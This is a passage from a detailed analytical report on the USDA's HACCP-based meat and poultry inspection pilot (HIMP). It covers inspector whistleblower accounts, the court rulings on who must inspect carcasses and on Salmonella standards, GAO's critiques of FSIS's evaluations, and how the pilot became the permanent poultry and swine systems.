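The Government Accountability Project's *Declaration* (2014) gives the account of a poultry inspector with almost 15 years' service. Under the old system, the inspector said, each inspector examined about 35 birds a minute, inside and out. In the pilot plant, the inspector sat at the end of the line while 165 to 180 birds a minute went by. A supervisor had said that inspectors were there only to "monitor". They could not write a noncompliance record for feces they saw at that station, but they could if it turned up in a random sample of ten birds. At another pilot plant, the inspector could not see inside the birds at all. The union's president, Delmer Jones, made the same complaint in Public Citizen's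 *Industry-Led Meat Inspection Program Sends Dirty Meat to Market* (2002), comparing the plants to a car wash that leaves the outside shiny while nobody checks the inside.

A hog inspector's statement, the Government Accountability Project's *Affidavit* (2015), is less hostile. The inspector called the pilot "not a bad idea" in general and said it had worked pretty well at first. According to the inspector, the union's lawsuit against the department then caused hard feelings, FSIS lost interest, and supervisors began siding with the company. The inspector said that for about four years inspectors had been ordered not to pull hogs off the line for trimming. The inspector also said contamination had "increased dramatically" but gave no counts, and blamed much of it on the very high electric current the plant used to stun hogs, which has little to do with who inspects the carcass.

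The third witness had spent more than ten years as a supervisor in a poultry plant before joining the government. In another *Declaration* that the Government Accountability Project published in 2014, the witness recalls that an inspector found the chiller at 42°F, above the limit of 40, and ordered a correction. After the inspector left, the company's HACCP coordinator changed nothing and recorded 40 degrees for the whole shift. Managers also used walkie-talkies to track inspectors and sped up the line to get diseased flocks past them.

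The statement does not describe this as a pilot plant, and government inspectors were on the line. It is good evidence that a company log can be false, and also evidence against the idea that the old inspection system kept plants honest. The false entry could have been discovered only because an inspector had taken a separate reading.

### Jobs, motives and the replies

Public Citizen's *GAO Report Confirms Criticisms of Meat Inspection System* (2002) says that FSIS consistently accused the whistleblowers of trying only to protect their jobs. The pilot did threaten those jobs. Purdy's *Whistleblower Report Attacks USDA Pilot at Hormel Plants* (2015) reports that Joe Ferguson, an inspector for 23 years, told the project that his hog line had gone from seven inspectors to three. But Ferguson had retired when his statement came out, and the former poultry supervisor no longer worked in poultry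 inspection. The union did not reject all change, either. Maloy's *HACCP Is Under Fire From Former Consumer Safety Inspector* reports that it helped write a proposal for redesigning inspection, which FSIS adopted with significant changes.

A more serious weakness is that the published statements leave out the plants' names, so outsiders cannot check the accounts against inspection records. The project also chose which statements to publish. GAO questioned pilot-plant inspectors itself, and its results are a better guide to how common these experiences were.

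The industry argued that under the pilot, company staff would remove diseased animals early, which would reduce cross-contamination and free inspectors to test where contamination was most likely. In November 2014 the Department of Agriculture reported on the hog pilot and found "no reason to discontinue" it. The next month an FSIS official, Philip Derfler, dismissed a journalist's "dire predictions" about the agency's direction as baseless. The journalist's reply in The New Republic, *Whistleblower USDA Food Inspectors on Hormel's Pork Plants*, noted that one pilot plant had received more food safety violations in 2012 than any other plant in the country. This could mean the plant was unusually dirty, but it also shows that inspectors there were still writing violations.

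The employees who fill in a log are best placed to know whether it is accurate, but they had less protection than the inspectors. In *The Jungle 2000*, 376 of 432 inspectors said company employees had secretly asked them for help because they feared retaliation. In September 1999 Virginia's supreme court denied job protection to a quality control inspector whom a poultry company had fired on suspicion of telling government inspectors about contamination. Among the inspectors surveyed, 118 of 254 knew of a company that had acted against suspected whistleblowers, and most of those inspectors said other workers had become more reluctant to talk.

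## Court rulings on who must inspect

In April 1998, more than a year before any plant tried the HIMP pilot, the inspectors' national union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), sued to stop it. A group of individual inspectors and an advocacy group called the Community Nutrition Institute were also plaintiffs. The plaintiffs argued that Congress had already decided who must inspect the birds, so FSIS had no authority to give the job to anyone else. They did not try to prove that company employees would miss more diseased birds than government inspectors did.

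### The pilot as FSIS first designed it

The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000) describes the plan FSIS published in 1998. Company employees were to take over sorting in stages, starting with defects that a knife can trim away, then conditions that condemn a whole carcass, and finally "all tasks related to slaughter control". FSIS inspectors would leave their fixed stations on the line. Some would do *oversight*, watching the employees work. Others would do *verification*, taking random samples of carcasses the employees had passed and checking them against performance standards.

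Under the old system, an inspector passed a carcass after examining it and finding no sign of *adulteration*, the legal term for diseased, contaminated or otherwise unfit meat. In the pilot, FSIS would treat a carcass as unadulterated because the agency had concluded that the plant's control systems were working. The 1996 rule had already taken this approach to cooking and chilling, and the pilot extended it to carcass inspection, the one task that Congress had explicitly assigned to inspectors.

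For livestock, section 604 of title 21 of the US Code tells the Secretary of Agriculture to have "inspectors appointed for that purpose" make a "post-mortem examination and inspection of the carcasses and parts thereof". For poultry, section 455(b) requires inspectors to make a "post mortem inspection of the carcass of each bird processed", and the poultry law defines an inspector as a federal or state employee or official. The union asked for an injunction against any arrangement in which a federal inspector did not inspect each carcass.

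Judge Royce Lamberth of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the government in September 1999. He held that the word "inspection" did not necessarily require a direct, physical examination of each carcass. Three plants began the pilot that month, and FSIS set tentative dates for 18 more.

### "People not carcasses"

The union appealed, and the D.C. Circuit reversed on June 30, 2000. The court applied the test for reviewing federal agencies from *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. Under *Chevron*, courts first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question in dispute, in which case the agency had to follow that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, courts accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable. FSIS's case therefore depended on the word "inspection" being ambiguous.

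Government lawyers pointed out that neither statute defines "inspect." They argued that a federal employee inspects a carcass by watching a plant employee examine it, and added that the oversight inspector would see every carcass go by.

Judge Randolph, writing for the court, replied that judges give a word its ordinary meaning when a statute leaves it undefined. The government did not deny that for some ninety years everyone had taken "inspection" to mean examining the carcass with the senses. Randolph reasoned that inspecting something ordinarily means paying close attention to it and judging it critically, and that a person can observe something without doing either, as a commander might with troops or a foreman with products on an assembly line. FSIS inspectors would therefore not be inspecting carcasses merely by having every one in view.

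He then compared the government's argument to saying that "umpires are pitchers because they carefully watch others throw baseballs". The court also objected that the company's own employees decided in the pilot whether a product was adulterated. It held that under both statutes, federal inspectors are meant to make this "critical determination". If the inspectors in the pilot were systematically inspecting anything, the court said, "they are inspecting people not carcasses". Because it found that Congress had spoken clearly, the court decided the case at *Chevron*'s first step and never asked whether the pilot was a reasonable policy.

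Some accounts overstate the scope of the ruling. Government Executive's *USDA workers must do meat inspections, court rules* (2000) reported that inspectors now had to do "hands-on inspections". The opinion did not say that inspectors must touch the carcass, and the courts later accepted a design in which inspectors on chicken lines only looked. Open Casebook's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Glickman*, a teaching note on food law, presents the case as a challenge to the move to HACCP, but the union had challenged only the pilot, and the 1996 rule stayed in force.

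The opinion also does not address whether meat from the pilot plants was any dirtier. The judges cited FSIS's reason for the change, which was that sight, touch and smell cannot detect Salmonella. This did not affect the result, because Congress can require a check that does little against bacteria. In the Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Appeals court says USDA can't let company workers inspect meat*, FSIS spokeswoman Beth Gaston said after the ruling that the agency was confident the plants' products were safe. She may have been right, but the ruling did not depend on whether the products were safe.

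### One inspector returns to the line

FSIS put some inspectors back rather than drop the pilot or ask Congress to change the law. By November 6, 2000, every pilot plant was using the new design.

| Design for a chicken line | What company employees do | What federal inspectors do | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Trim or remove birds as inspectors direct | Examine every bird from fixed stations, usually three to a line | No challenge |
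| First pilot, 1999 | Do all the sorting | Watch the employees and sample the birds they pass | Unlawful, June 2000 |
| Redesigned pilot, 2000 | Sort, trim and wash first | One looks at every bird just before the chiller, and another moves about and samples | Lawful, January 2001 and March 2002 |

Hog plants kept federal inspectors at up to three places, to inspect the head, the organs and the carcass. The wording of the statutes may explain the difference from poultry plants, since the livestock law covers "carcasses and parts thereof" and the poultry provision mentions only the carcass.

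The new inspector at the end of the chicken line was there mainly for legal reasons. GAO's *Weaknesses in Meat and Poultry Inspection Pilot Should Be Addressed Before Implementation* (2001) describes the job as a visual examination of each carcass "to comply with a court mandate". A second, the verification inspector, picked 80 birds per line each shift to examine more closely. On a line that processes 43,000 birds a shift, that is about one in 540, close to the one in 500 that the National Research Council's committee suggested in 1987.

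The union went back to Judge Lamberth and argued that the redesigned pilot was still illegal because company employees made the first decision about each bird. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2001), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he declared the original pilot unlawful, as the appeals court required, but upheld the new one. He wrote that if the law barred employees from making any such decision, a worker who saw a carcass crawling with maggots would have to leave it on the line and hope that the inspector noticed.

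Judge Lamberth's reading of the appeals court's opinion was less convincing. The appeals court had written that "delegating the task of inspecting carcasses to plant employees" violated the statutes. Lamberth said the sentence would mean the same if it condemned "merely observing" the employees, so it was not about delegation. That is a generous paraphrase, but it gave FSIS a workable rule that employees may sort carcasses first if a federal inspector examines every one that is left.

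The union also argued that these examinations were too cursory to count as inspection. It submitted sworn statements that lines ran at up to 215 birds a minute, that inspectors stood four to ten feet away, and that they could not stop the line when they saw a defect. At that speed, an inspector has just over a quarter of a second per bird. The union added that nobody was examining the birds' urinary systems, a step described as necessary in a textbook on meat hygiene.

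FSIS disputed the statements, and Lamberth declined to decide who was right. He reasoned that Congress had not addressed line speeds or chicken kidneys, so "inspection" was ambiguous on those matters and the agency could choose any reasonable method. He thought judges should not evaluate an inspection system in that much technical detail. He noted that the union had not rebutted FSIS's evidence that examining the organs could reveal only one virus, which does not infect people. He also refused the union's request to gather more evidence, remarking that its members had "excellent seats" from which to watch what inspectors did.

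The judge upheld the pilot without finding out how well it worked. GAO's comparison of the two designs suggests that bringing back the inspector made little measurable difference to visible feces, which stayed about the same in nine of ten chicken plants.

AFGE appealed in February 2001, saying that consumers were best protected when federal inspectors did the inspecting. No court in the case tested that safety claim. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Gov. Employees v. Veneman* (2002), Judge Randolph, who had written the 2000 opinion, agreed that the dispute had changed. Federal inspectors were now examining carcasses, and the court had to decide whether their work amounted to inspection.

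He used an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to explain how a word could be plain in 2000 and open to argument in 2002. A rule that no vehicle may enter a park clearly keeps out a truck, but it is less clear whether it keeps out a bicycle. Whether a statute is ambiguous depends on the situation it is applied to. On March 29, 2002, the D.C. Circuit held that the redesigned pilot was lawful because federal inspectors personally examined each carcass leaving the line.

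FSIS's victory was narrow. The agency had redesigned the pilot without writing a new regulation, and the court gave the program no more standing than an agency's opinion letters. It applied *Skidmore*, an older and weaker form of deference in which judges treat an agency's view as informed but not binding. The court also warned that its decision might not predict how judges would treat a permanent regulation. AFGE's president, Bobby Harnage, pointed to the warning and promised to sue if FSIS extended the pilot to all plants. The union later sued over the 2014 poultry rule.

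### Salmonella tests and the power to close a plant

While the union was arguing that FSIS had given companies too much control, a Texas beef grinder argued in a separate case that the agency's authority over companies went too far. The grinder's case weakened HACCP as FSIS had designed it more than the union's did.

Supreme Beef Processors put its HACCP plan into effect in June 1998, and FSIS began testing its ground beef that November. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, recounted these facts in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Dept. of Agriculture* (2001). FSIS had set the standard for ground beef at 7.5 percent, its estimate of the national average.

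| Test set | Start | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 2, 1998 | 47 percent positive | FSIS ordered immediate action, then delayed the next set at the company's request |
| Second | April 12, 1999 | 20.8 percent positive | The company appealed, saying its own parallel samples showed 7.5 percent, and FSIS refused |
| Third | August 27, 1999 | Heading for failure after five weeks | FSIS gave notice on October 19 that it intended to suspend inspection |

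Between the second and third sets, FSIS gave the company another 60 days because it had promised to install a 180-degree water supply on its trimming lines. FSIS withdrew the extension when it learned that the company was only considering the change. In October the company promised to meet the standard within 180 days but did not explain specifically how. It sued on the day FSIS planned to pull its inspectors, and the trial judge blocked FSIS from doing so.

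The company blamed the beef trimmings it bought from other plants, which it said carried more Salmonella than other cuts. FSIS did not dispute this and conceded that a perfectly clean plant could fail the tests because of contaminated supplies. In May 2000 the trial judge held that *Chevron* did not allow the department "to deem a sanitary plant insanitary", according to the LSU Law Center's *Can the DOA use HACCP to Inspect Meet Processors*.

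The Fifth Circuit affirmed on December 6, 2001. By then the company was in liquidation, and the National Meat Association, an industry group, had joined the case to defend the judgment. The court based its argument on two definitions of adulterated meat.

One legal definition of adulterated meat covers meat that contains a substance likely to make it harmful. FSIS agreed that Salmonella on raw meat does not meet this definition, because ordinary cooking kills it. The court quoted a 1974 decision saying that American housewives and cooks "normally are not ignorant or stupid". FSIS relied on another definition, which covers meat that a plant has prepared or stored in conditions so dirty that the meat may have been "rendered injurious to health". The court held that "rendered" means the harmful change has to happen at the plant, so FSIS could not use this definition to regulate bacteria already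 in the meat on arrival.

FSIS replied that Salmonella was a stand-in for how well the plant controlled germs in general. The court accepted that FSIS could regulate a plant's controls, but said the test could not separate the effect of those controls from the quality of the raw meat. FSIS tested only the finished beef, so it did not know how contaminated the trimmings had been. FSIS also argued, correctly, that grinding spreads bacteria from infected pieces to clean ones. The court thought this irrelevant because Salmonella was not an adulterant.

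This reading of the statute is defensible, but it makes little sense as food safety policy because a grinder can choose its suppliers. FSIS had said in 1996 that grinders might need to write Salmonella limits into their purchase contracts, since they could not use the carcass-cleaning methods available to slaughterhouses. The LSU Law Center warned that if contaminated beef made someone ill, a jury would probably have little sympathy for a company that had failed its tests and gone to court to stay open.

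The ruling did not bind other appeals courts or affect FSIS's power over *E. coli* O157:H7, which the agency already treated as an adulterant. But its reasoning could apply beyond grinders. Cattle and hogs also carry Salmonella into slaughterhouses, and the court declined to define exactly when preparation begins after raw material arrives at a plant.

### Why the company's plan came to matter more

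Under the 1996 rule, if a plant failed three sets of tests, FSIS could conclude that its HACCP plan was inadequate and suspend inspection without identifying the flaw in the plan. This made up for inspectors' limited ability to judge a plan's science, since an inspector who could not evaluate a hazard analysis could still count the positives in a set of 53 tests.

After *Supreme Beef*, FSIS could no longer infer from failed *Salmonella* tests alone that a plant was insanitary. It could still collect samples and look more closely at a plant after a bad set, but to close the plant it needed evidence of poor controls or insanitary conditions inside. Much of that evidence has to come from the HACCP plan and logs, which the company writes. At Supreme Beef, nearly half the samples had tested positive within months of the company adopting its plan, and the opinion does not mention any breach of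 the plan.

The Fifth Circuit left FSIS another option, saying that rules about what a plant does to its product were acceptable even when the bacteria came from outside. It distinguished an earlier case, *Nova Scotia Food Products*, in which another appeals court had let the Food and Drug Administration require smokehouses to heat and salt fish enough to stop the growth of botulism spores. FSIS had dropped chilling and antimicrobial requirements of this kind from the final HACCP rule, while keeping the kind of requirement the Fifth Circuit struck down.

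The department's leaders said public health would not suffer. The Consumer Federation of America (2002) disputed this the following July, citing a draft statement from GAO. According to the group, FSIS was taking almost a year and a half to make sure plants met the Salmonella standard and was slow to review plants in depth. The court was not responsible for all of this delay, because some of it predates the ruling. Supreme Beef itself had almost a year between its first test and the notice of suspension.

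The two appeals court rulings required FSIS to keep a government inspector looking at every carcass, which does little against bacteria. In Texas, they also barred the agency from closing a grinder for repeatedly failing a test that detects bacteria. Both rulings rested on the wording of old statutes, so only Congress could fully change the results.

In December 2001, eleven days after the *Supreme Beef* decision, GAO repeated an earlier request that Congress consider revising sections 604 and 455. The change would let FSIS replace carcass-by-carcass inspection with government oversight and verification, so that it could concentrate its inspectors on the most serious risks. This would have legalized something close to the first pilot. GAO thought the approach had merit in principle, but it concluded in the same report that the pilot's design was too weak to show whether the new system worked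 as well as the old one. It was therefore asking Congress to remove the legal obstacle before anyone had good evidence for the replacement. The proposal also did not address Salmonella standards.

Because Congress did not remove the inspection requirement, the permanent systems that FSIS adopted for poultry in 2014 and hogs in 2019 keep federal inspectors on the slaughter line.

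## The pilot project that put company employees on the slaughter line

When FSIS began the HIMP pilot, it said it would count the new system as a success only if plants did at least as well as under the old one. The courts never examined whether they did. The evidence comes from a contractor's measurements, FSIS's own figures and two GAO reviews, in 2001 and 2013. Both times, GAO liked the idea behind the pilot but faulted the evidence FSIS offered for it.

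### The redesigned line

A chicken plant that joined the pilot gave the sorting of birds to its own employees, called sorters. It also had to add at least one critical control point for conditions such as septicemia to its HACCP plan, according to FSIS's *HACCP-Based-Inspection Models Project*, a web page that collects the agency's statements on the pilot. A separate plan covered bruises, feathers and other quality defects.

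After the 2000 court ruling, FSIS put an inspector back on the line, who saw the back of each bird after its organs had been removed. FSIS thought this was enough to identify every poultry disease except avian visceral leukosis, which is viral and spreads through a whole flock, so it also had the organs of the first 300 birds in each flock examined.

The offline inspector read the company's records and sampled 80 birds per line each shift, in eight sets of ten, compared with two sets of ten under traditional inspection. GAO calculated in 2001 that the 14 chicken and hog plants in the pilot needed 202 inspectors on the slaughter floor, down from 259, although at three plants the pilot wasn't the only reason for the change.

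Whistleblowers complained in their statements that online inspectors could not write up feces they saw. The reason is that a pilot plant could place its control point for feces either before or after the online inspector, as GAO explained in 2013. If it came after, the inspector could not cite the plant because the company still had a chance to clean the bird. But online inspectors at traditional plants didn't write those citations either. They ordered the bird cleaned, and offline inspectors wrote the citations.

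### A standard from twelfth place

FSIS hired the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), a nonprofit research organization, to find out what the old system achieved. At each of 16 volunteer chicken plants, RTI's veterinarians examined about 2,000 birds that government inspectors had already passed and recorded the defects the inspectors had missed.

FSIS then ranked the plants from best to worst on each of the seven types of defect and set the standard at the 12th-place result. For inflamed air sacs and similar diseases, for example, the 12th-place plant had 1.7 percent of birds with the defect, so the standard allowed 1.7 percent. Twelve plants already complied and four would have to improve. FSIS told GAO it had chosen 12th place so that most participants could meet the standards, and called the standards a reasonable tightening.

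Thomas Billy, then the FSIS administrator, said the pilot "raises the bar". It did so for the four worst plants on each defect. A plant that had ranked first could slip to the 12th-place result and still pass, so the standards could not guarantee that each plant would do as well as before. FSIS made an exception for the two food safety categories, setting both standards at zero instead of at the 12th-place results, which were 0.05 percent for septicemia and toxemia and 1.5 percent for visible feces.

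### FSIS's first results

In July 2000, less than three weeks after it lost in the appeals court, FSIS announced that visible feces had fallen by 92 percent at seven plants. Billy also said that 5.5 percent of the plants' samples contained Salmonella, compared with 10.3 percent nationally, and he took this as proof that the agency's strategy was working.

The right comparison is with the plants' own Salmonella rate before the pilot, not the national figure. An FSIS fact sheet puts that earlier rate at 6.1 percent for the same seven plants, already well below the national rate, and it fell by 0.6 points under the pilot. With 300 samples per plant in each period, chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

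Billy's figures the following month had a similar flaw. He said the rate of birds with visible feces had dropped from 1.5 percent to 0.2 percent. The 0.2 was an average for seven pilot plants, but the 1.5 appears to be the 12th-best of the 16 plants' baseline results. The measurements also came from different people, RTI's veterinarians for the baseline and FSIS inspectors for the later results. The rate probably did fall, because RTI also measured a decline, but Billy's figures don't show by how much.

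### What GAO thought of the design

GAO's 2001 review had before-and-after data from 11 of the country's 186 chicken plants. Sixteen had volunteered, but five dropped out after the baseline data were collected, some because the court case had made the pilot's future uncertain. The 11 were in seven states, mostly in the South, and none was very small. GAO estimated that FSIS would have needed 125 randomly chosen plants to draw conclusions about the whole industry. FSIS correctly replied that it had no power to force plants to take part. It also said that its volunteers were typical, but GAO answered that plants that volunteer may be better run to begin with.

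The lack of a control group was a bigger problem. Most plants added brushes, water washes or antimicrobial rinses after the baseline, and any of these could have made the birds cleaner. FSIS said it was testing a whole system, including any improvements companies chose to make. That was reasonable if the old system discouraged such improvements. But plants under traditional inspection could buy rinses too, and FSIS did not track any of them over the same period, so it could not know how many did or how much cleaner their birds became. It also kept no record of which changes each pilot plant had made.

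FSIS could have had a control group cheaply by continuing to measure the five plants that dropped out. Two large plants also offered to run half their lines under each system, which would have held the flocks, managers and season constant. FSIS refused because it thought two systems in one plant would be too hard to run, and both plants left the pilot. It had also decided not to assign some volunteers to a control group because it felt that excluding them from the new system would be unfair.

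RTI's six-week sampling periods were another weakness, because Salmonella varies with the season. FSIS argued that the plants' sampling periods together covered enough of the year, but GAO pointed out that RTI had collected no samples at any pilot plant from January through April.

### What the contractor measured

GAO compared each of the 11 plants with its own baseline and counted only changes that were statistically significant.

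| What RTI measured | Allowed | Plants that met the standard (of 11) | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septicemia and toxemia | 0% | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Visible feces | 0% | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Inflamed air sacs and similar diseases | 1.7% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Bruises and sores | 52.5% | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Partly digested food | 18.6% | 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Feathers and oil glands | 80.0% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
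| Scraps of gut | 20.8% | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Salmonella | 20.0% | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Generic *E. coli* | Set ranges | Not reported by plant | 2 | 9 | 0 |

No plant met all seven defect standards. Only one of 11 reached zero feces, but even a plant that lets through one bird in a thousand with feces on it will fail a zero standard about 86 percent of the time in a sample of 2,000 birds. Comparing each plant with its own past is more useful, and on feces that comparison favors the pilot, since four plants improved and none got worse.

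Salmonella results, by contrast, got worse at five plants, stayed the same at four and improved at two, although FSIS had said the pilot would have to do at least as well as the old system. This does not prove that company sorters spread Salmonella, because a plant that RTI sampled in a cool month before the change and a warm month after it could easily look worse. But the same weakness in the design undermines the good results, which FSIS quoted without mentioning the weakness.

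Eight of the 11 plants failed a standard that allowed 80 percent of birds to have feathers or oil glands left on them, which FSIS said workers could remove later in the cutting area. But when FSIS's own inspectors checked ten of the same plants, they found that all ten met the standard. The inspectors' figures covered a longer period and many more birds, which may explain part of the difference. FSIS agreed that the discrepancy needed investigation.

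In January 2002 FSIS said it had collected more than a million food safety samples and 350,000 quality samples, and that "all data collected shows improvement". GAO found otherwise partly because it looked at plants individually, while FSIS averaged results across plants. Averages are reasonable for judging a national policy, but they can hide a failing plant, which matters to the people who eat its chicken.

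### More violations, or more looking

Inspectors at the 11 plants wrote more noncompliance records for feces after the switch than before. At one plant they wrote 469 in ten months. Critics saw such figures as a sign of dirtier chicken, while FSIS said its inspectors now had more time and checked four times as many birds.

Suppose 1.5 percent of the birds at a plant carry visible feces. A sample of 20 birds has a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.985²⁰) of including at least one of them, and a sample of 80 has a 70 percent chance (1 − 0.985⁸⁰). On average, the inspector finds 0.3 dirty birds a shift with the smaller sample and 1.2 with the larger one, so violations quadruple with no change in the plant.

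So the extra sampling alone could account for a fourfold rise. At one plant, though, records for feces rose more than twentyfold, so the extra sampling leaves at least a fivefold increase unexplained. FSIS also said that staff shortages had sometimes kept inspectors from finishing their 20 checks under the old system. For shortages to explain the rest, inspectors would have had to average only about four birds a shift. That is possible at a badly understaffed plant, but it would mean that they had been doing only about a fifth of the required checks.

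At some other plants, the number of records did not even double. If inspectors there checked four times as many birds and were just as strict, they found less than half as many violations per bird, so those plants were probably cleaner.

It also gives a rough check on FSIS's claim that the share of birds with feces had fallen from 1.5 percent to 0.2 percent. At 0.2 percent, checking 80 birds a shift would find an average of 0.16 dirty ones, about half the 0.3 expected from 20 birds at the old rate. Violations should have fallen despite the extra checks, but they rose. Either the drop was smaller than FSIS said, or inspectors under the old system had missed or ignored a lot of feces. The records don't show which, and they are a crude count of dirty birds because one record could cover several.

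Despite the violations, FSIS let every plant stay in the pilot, including one where more than 90 percent of the feces records described repeat failures. It notified two plants of their repeated violations and told GAO it was still considering how many repeat violations would lead to further action. Under the pilot, companies were supposed to do the sorting while the government held them to a result. More than a year in, FSIS had not decided what would happen to a company that kept missing that result.

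### What the inspectors in the pilot thought

GAO sent a questionnaire to every inspector and veterinarian that FSIS listed at the pilot plants, and 210 of 225 replied. Their responses are much better evidence of what inspectors generally thought than the 2000 survey by the Government Accountability Project, which got usable answers from 19 percent.

Of those who replied, 71 percent thought product safety was the same or better under the pilot, while 24 percent preferred the traditional system for safety and 39 percent preferred it for quality. About 60 percent said the lines ran too fast to ensure safety. The pilot, unlike the traditional system, set no limit on line speed.

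Most of these inspectors had been promoted when their plants joined the pilot, and FSIS had warned in August 2000 that it would have to revoke more than 200 promotions if the union won its injunction. They therefore had something to gain from the pilot, while union members elsewhere had something to lose. Many also found the work physically easier, and 62 wrote that they were glad to stop making the same hand movements all day. Even so, 30 wrote that the zero-tolerance rule for feces was poorly enforced, and some added that the online inspector could not see inside the bird.

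The people doing the work thought, by 57 percent to 27 percent, that the design with an online inspector was safer than the one the court struck down. They seem to have valued the inspector whom FSIS put back for legal reasons, although FSIS's own measurements of feces barely changed.

### How Australia and Canada did it

Australia and Canada had tried the same idea, and GAO visited both countries. Australia began in 1992 with three plants that replaced government inspectors with their own staff, and paired each with a similar plant nearby that kept the old system. The government inspection service reported that the three did at least as well as the plants they were paired with, and a scientific panel that included meat inspectors' representatives endorsed the findings. All plants selling within Australia later moved to the new system. A version for exporters followed in 1996.

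Canada tested its program at four chicken plants, which produced about a tenth of the country's chicken. Canada used no control group and did not choose the plants at random, so its results are open to much the same objections as the American ones. GAO did not assess how sound either country's study was.

The conditions attached to the new role differed more than the science did.

| | United States, 2001 | Australia (export plants) | Canada |
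|---|---|---|---|
| Training of company sorters | Each plant decides; 4 to 80 hours in class | About 600 hours in class | Government course, taught to the plant's trainers |
| Test | Nine of 14 plants chose to set one | Exam, then a state license | Exam and timed tests on the line, repeated every six months |
| Statistical process control | Encouraged | Required | Used in government audits |
| A plant that keeps failing | Stays in the pilot | Government veterinarian can withdraw sorters' licenses | Loses its license for the program |

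Statistical process control means charting a plant's defect rate over time so that managers can notice when it starts to drift and act before the rate exceeds a standard. A zero standard for feces gives no such warning, and an 80 percent allowance for feathers gives very little.

Canada also phased plants in. Government inspectors backed up the company's sorters for a trial period, and a plant had to pass an audit before it went further. After that, a government inspector no longer had to look at every bird unless the plant exported to the United States and American rules required it. Canada gave companies more of the inspection work than the United States did.

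GAO recommended all of this for the United States, including mandatory training and admitting only plants with good records. FSIS defended the pilot's design, saying that before-and-after studies are common and that an outside expert had reviewed the design, but it accepted the recommendations. In January 2002 Undersecretary Murano promised a proposal that year for training, a phased start and statistical control of quality defects. FSIS did not propose a poultry rule until January 2012. In 2013 the pilot still did not require training for sorters, and FSIS explained that its inspectors watched the line and could make the plant correct mistakes.

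### The 2011 evaluation and GAO's second review

By 2007 the pilot had reached the limit of 20 chicken plants that FSIS had agreed on with the inspectors' union. Eighteen of the 20 were large, and the country had 224 chicken plants in all, according to *Public Health Lessons from HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project*, an FSIS presentation (Lange, 2007). In 2011 the agency published its *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP)*, which it used to justify the 2012 proposal.

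This time FSIS had a comparison group of 64 plants with output, line speeds and locations similar to those of the 20 pilot plants. It concluded that the new system would keep chicken at least as safe. GAO's 2013 review found two serious problems with this analysis.

Salmonella was significantly lower at the pilot plants from 2006 to 2008, but not in the last two years of the data. FSIS used samples from its routine testing program, which concentrated on plants with the most positive results. The set of plants sampled changed every year, and officials could not tell GAO how many were sampled in any year. If a plant with many positive results was in the sample one year and out the next, the averages could change even if conditions at every plant stayed the same.

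The other problem was the data that FSIS left out. Inspectors had recorded more than a decade of results at the pilot plants, but FSIS analyzed only the first two years and roughly the last two. The rest was on paper forms stored at the plants, and officials said it would take too much labor to compile. That is a poor reason for a project whose purpose was to produce evidence. Results from only those years can't show whether plants improved steadily, got worse in the middle or differed from one another.

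One group that GAO interviewed had also found, in FSIS's figures, that offline inspectors detected food safety defects at a much higher rate than online inspectors did. FSIS answered that the two jobs were different and the rates not directly comparable. Offline inspectors have more time with each bird, so they should find more. But the gap also implies that a fair number of birds with defects got past the online inspector, whom FSIS cited as its safeguard whenever critics said that company sorters had a conflict of interest.

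GAO also criticized how FSIS had calculated the rule's costs and benefits. FSIS estimated the new system's cost for all 335 chicken and turkey plants from a 2001 survey answered by 12 chicken plants. It also predicted that extra offline checks would prevent between 1,540 and 10,547 illnesses, but gave too little detail about its method for GAO to judge the estimate.

The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to disclose such limitations and to collect better data on hogs. It objected to GAO's description of the pilot's purpose as using inspectors more efficiently, because the agency now gave more weight to public health. GAO replied that it had taken the purpose from official notices because the department could not produce a document that defined it. In Food Safety News' *Full Disclosure*, FSIS denied that GAO had discredited the proposal and said it was already carrying out both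 recommendations. GAO had called the move toward risk-based inspection a positive step but questioned whether the evidence supported the rule.

FSIS stood by its conclusions when it issued the final poultry rule in 2014. It cited the 2011 evaluation as showing that plants with more offline inspection complied better with sanitation and HACCP rules and had lower levels of visible feces. It claimed only "equivalent or lower levels" of Salmonella. This cautious claim fits the record fairly well, but it is much weaker than the "spectacular results" that Billy announced in 2000.

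### Turkeys and hogs

The 2014 rule covered turkeys as well, although FSIS never published an evaluation of the five turkey plants in the pilot. It said that five were too few to reveal much. Its risk assessment suggested that turkey plants in the pilot had less Salmonella and Campylobacter, but for most purposes FSIS assumed that its findings on chickens would hold for turkeys, because workers slaughter them in similar ways. This assumption is open to some doubt, because the agency tested chickens by rinsing the whole bird and turkeys by wiping parts of the skin with a sponge, and it had said that it did not propose to compare the two sets of results.

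The hog pilot was just as small, covering five of the country's 608 plants. FSIS set the standards in the same way, placing each one slightly below the fourth-best result among the five baseline plants. In May 2013, FSIS had still published no evaluation, and the department's Inspector General criticized it for never seriously assessing whether the pilot had made pork safer.

FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP) for Market Hogs* (2014) followed 18 months later. It found that the pilot plants performed as well as other hog plants and that their inspectors did 1.4 times more offline checks, according to Food Safety News' *Food Safety at Hog HIMP Plants on Par With Other Inspection Systems*. GAO had seen a draft in 2013 and warned that it used the same kind of analysis as the chicken evaluation. FSIS officials agreed that conclusions from five plants would be weak.

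FSIS was cautious in its claims about the hog pilot, at least at first. A spokesperson quoted in Food Safety News' *USDA Inspectors Condemn Hog HIMP Model* said the agency would need more analysis, including a risk assessment, to know how the pilot affected illness and whether it could extend the program to other plants.

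## The permanent poultry and swine systems and the fight over line speeds

FSIS made the pilot's division of labor permanent with the New Poultry Inspection System (NPIS) in 2014 and the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS) in 2019. Under both voluntary systems, company employees sort the carcasses before a government inspector looks at each one. Since then, the argument has mostly been about how fast carcasses may move past that inspector.

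### What a plant takes on

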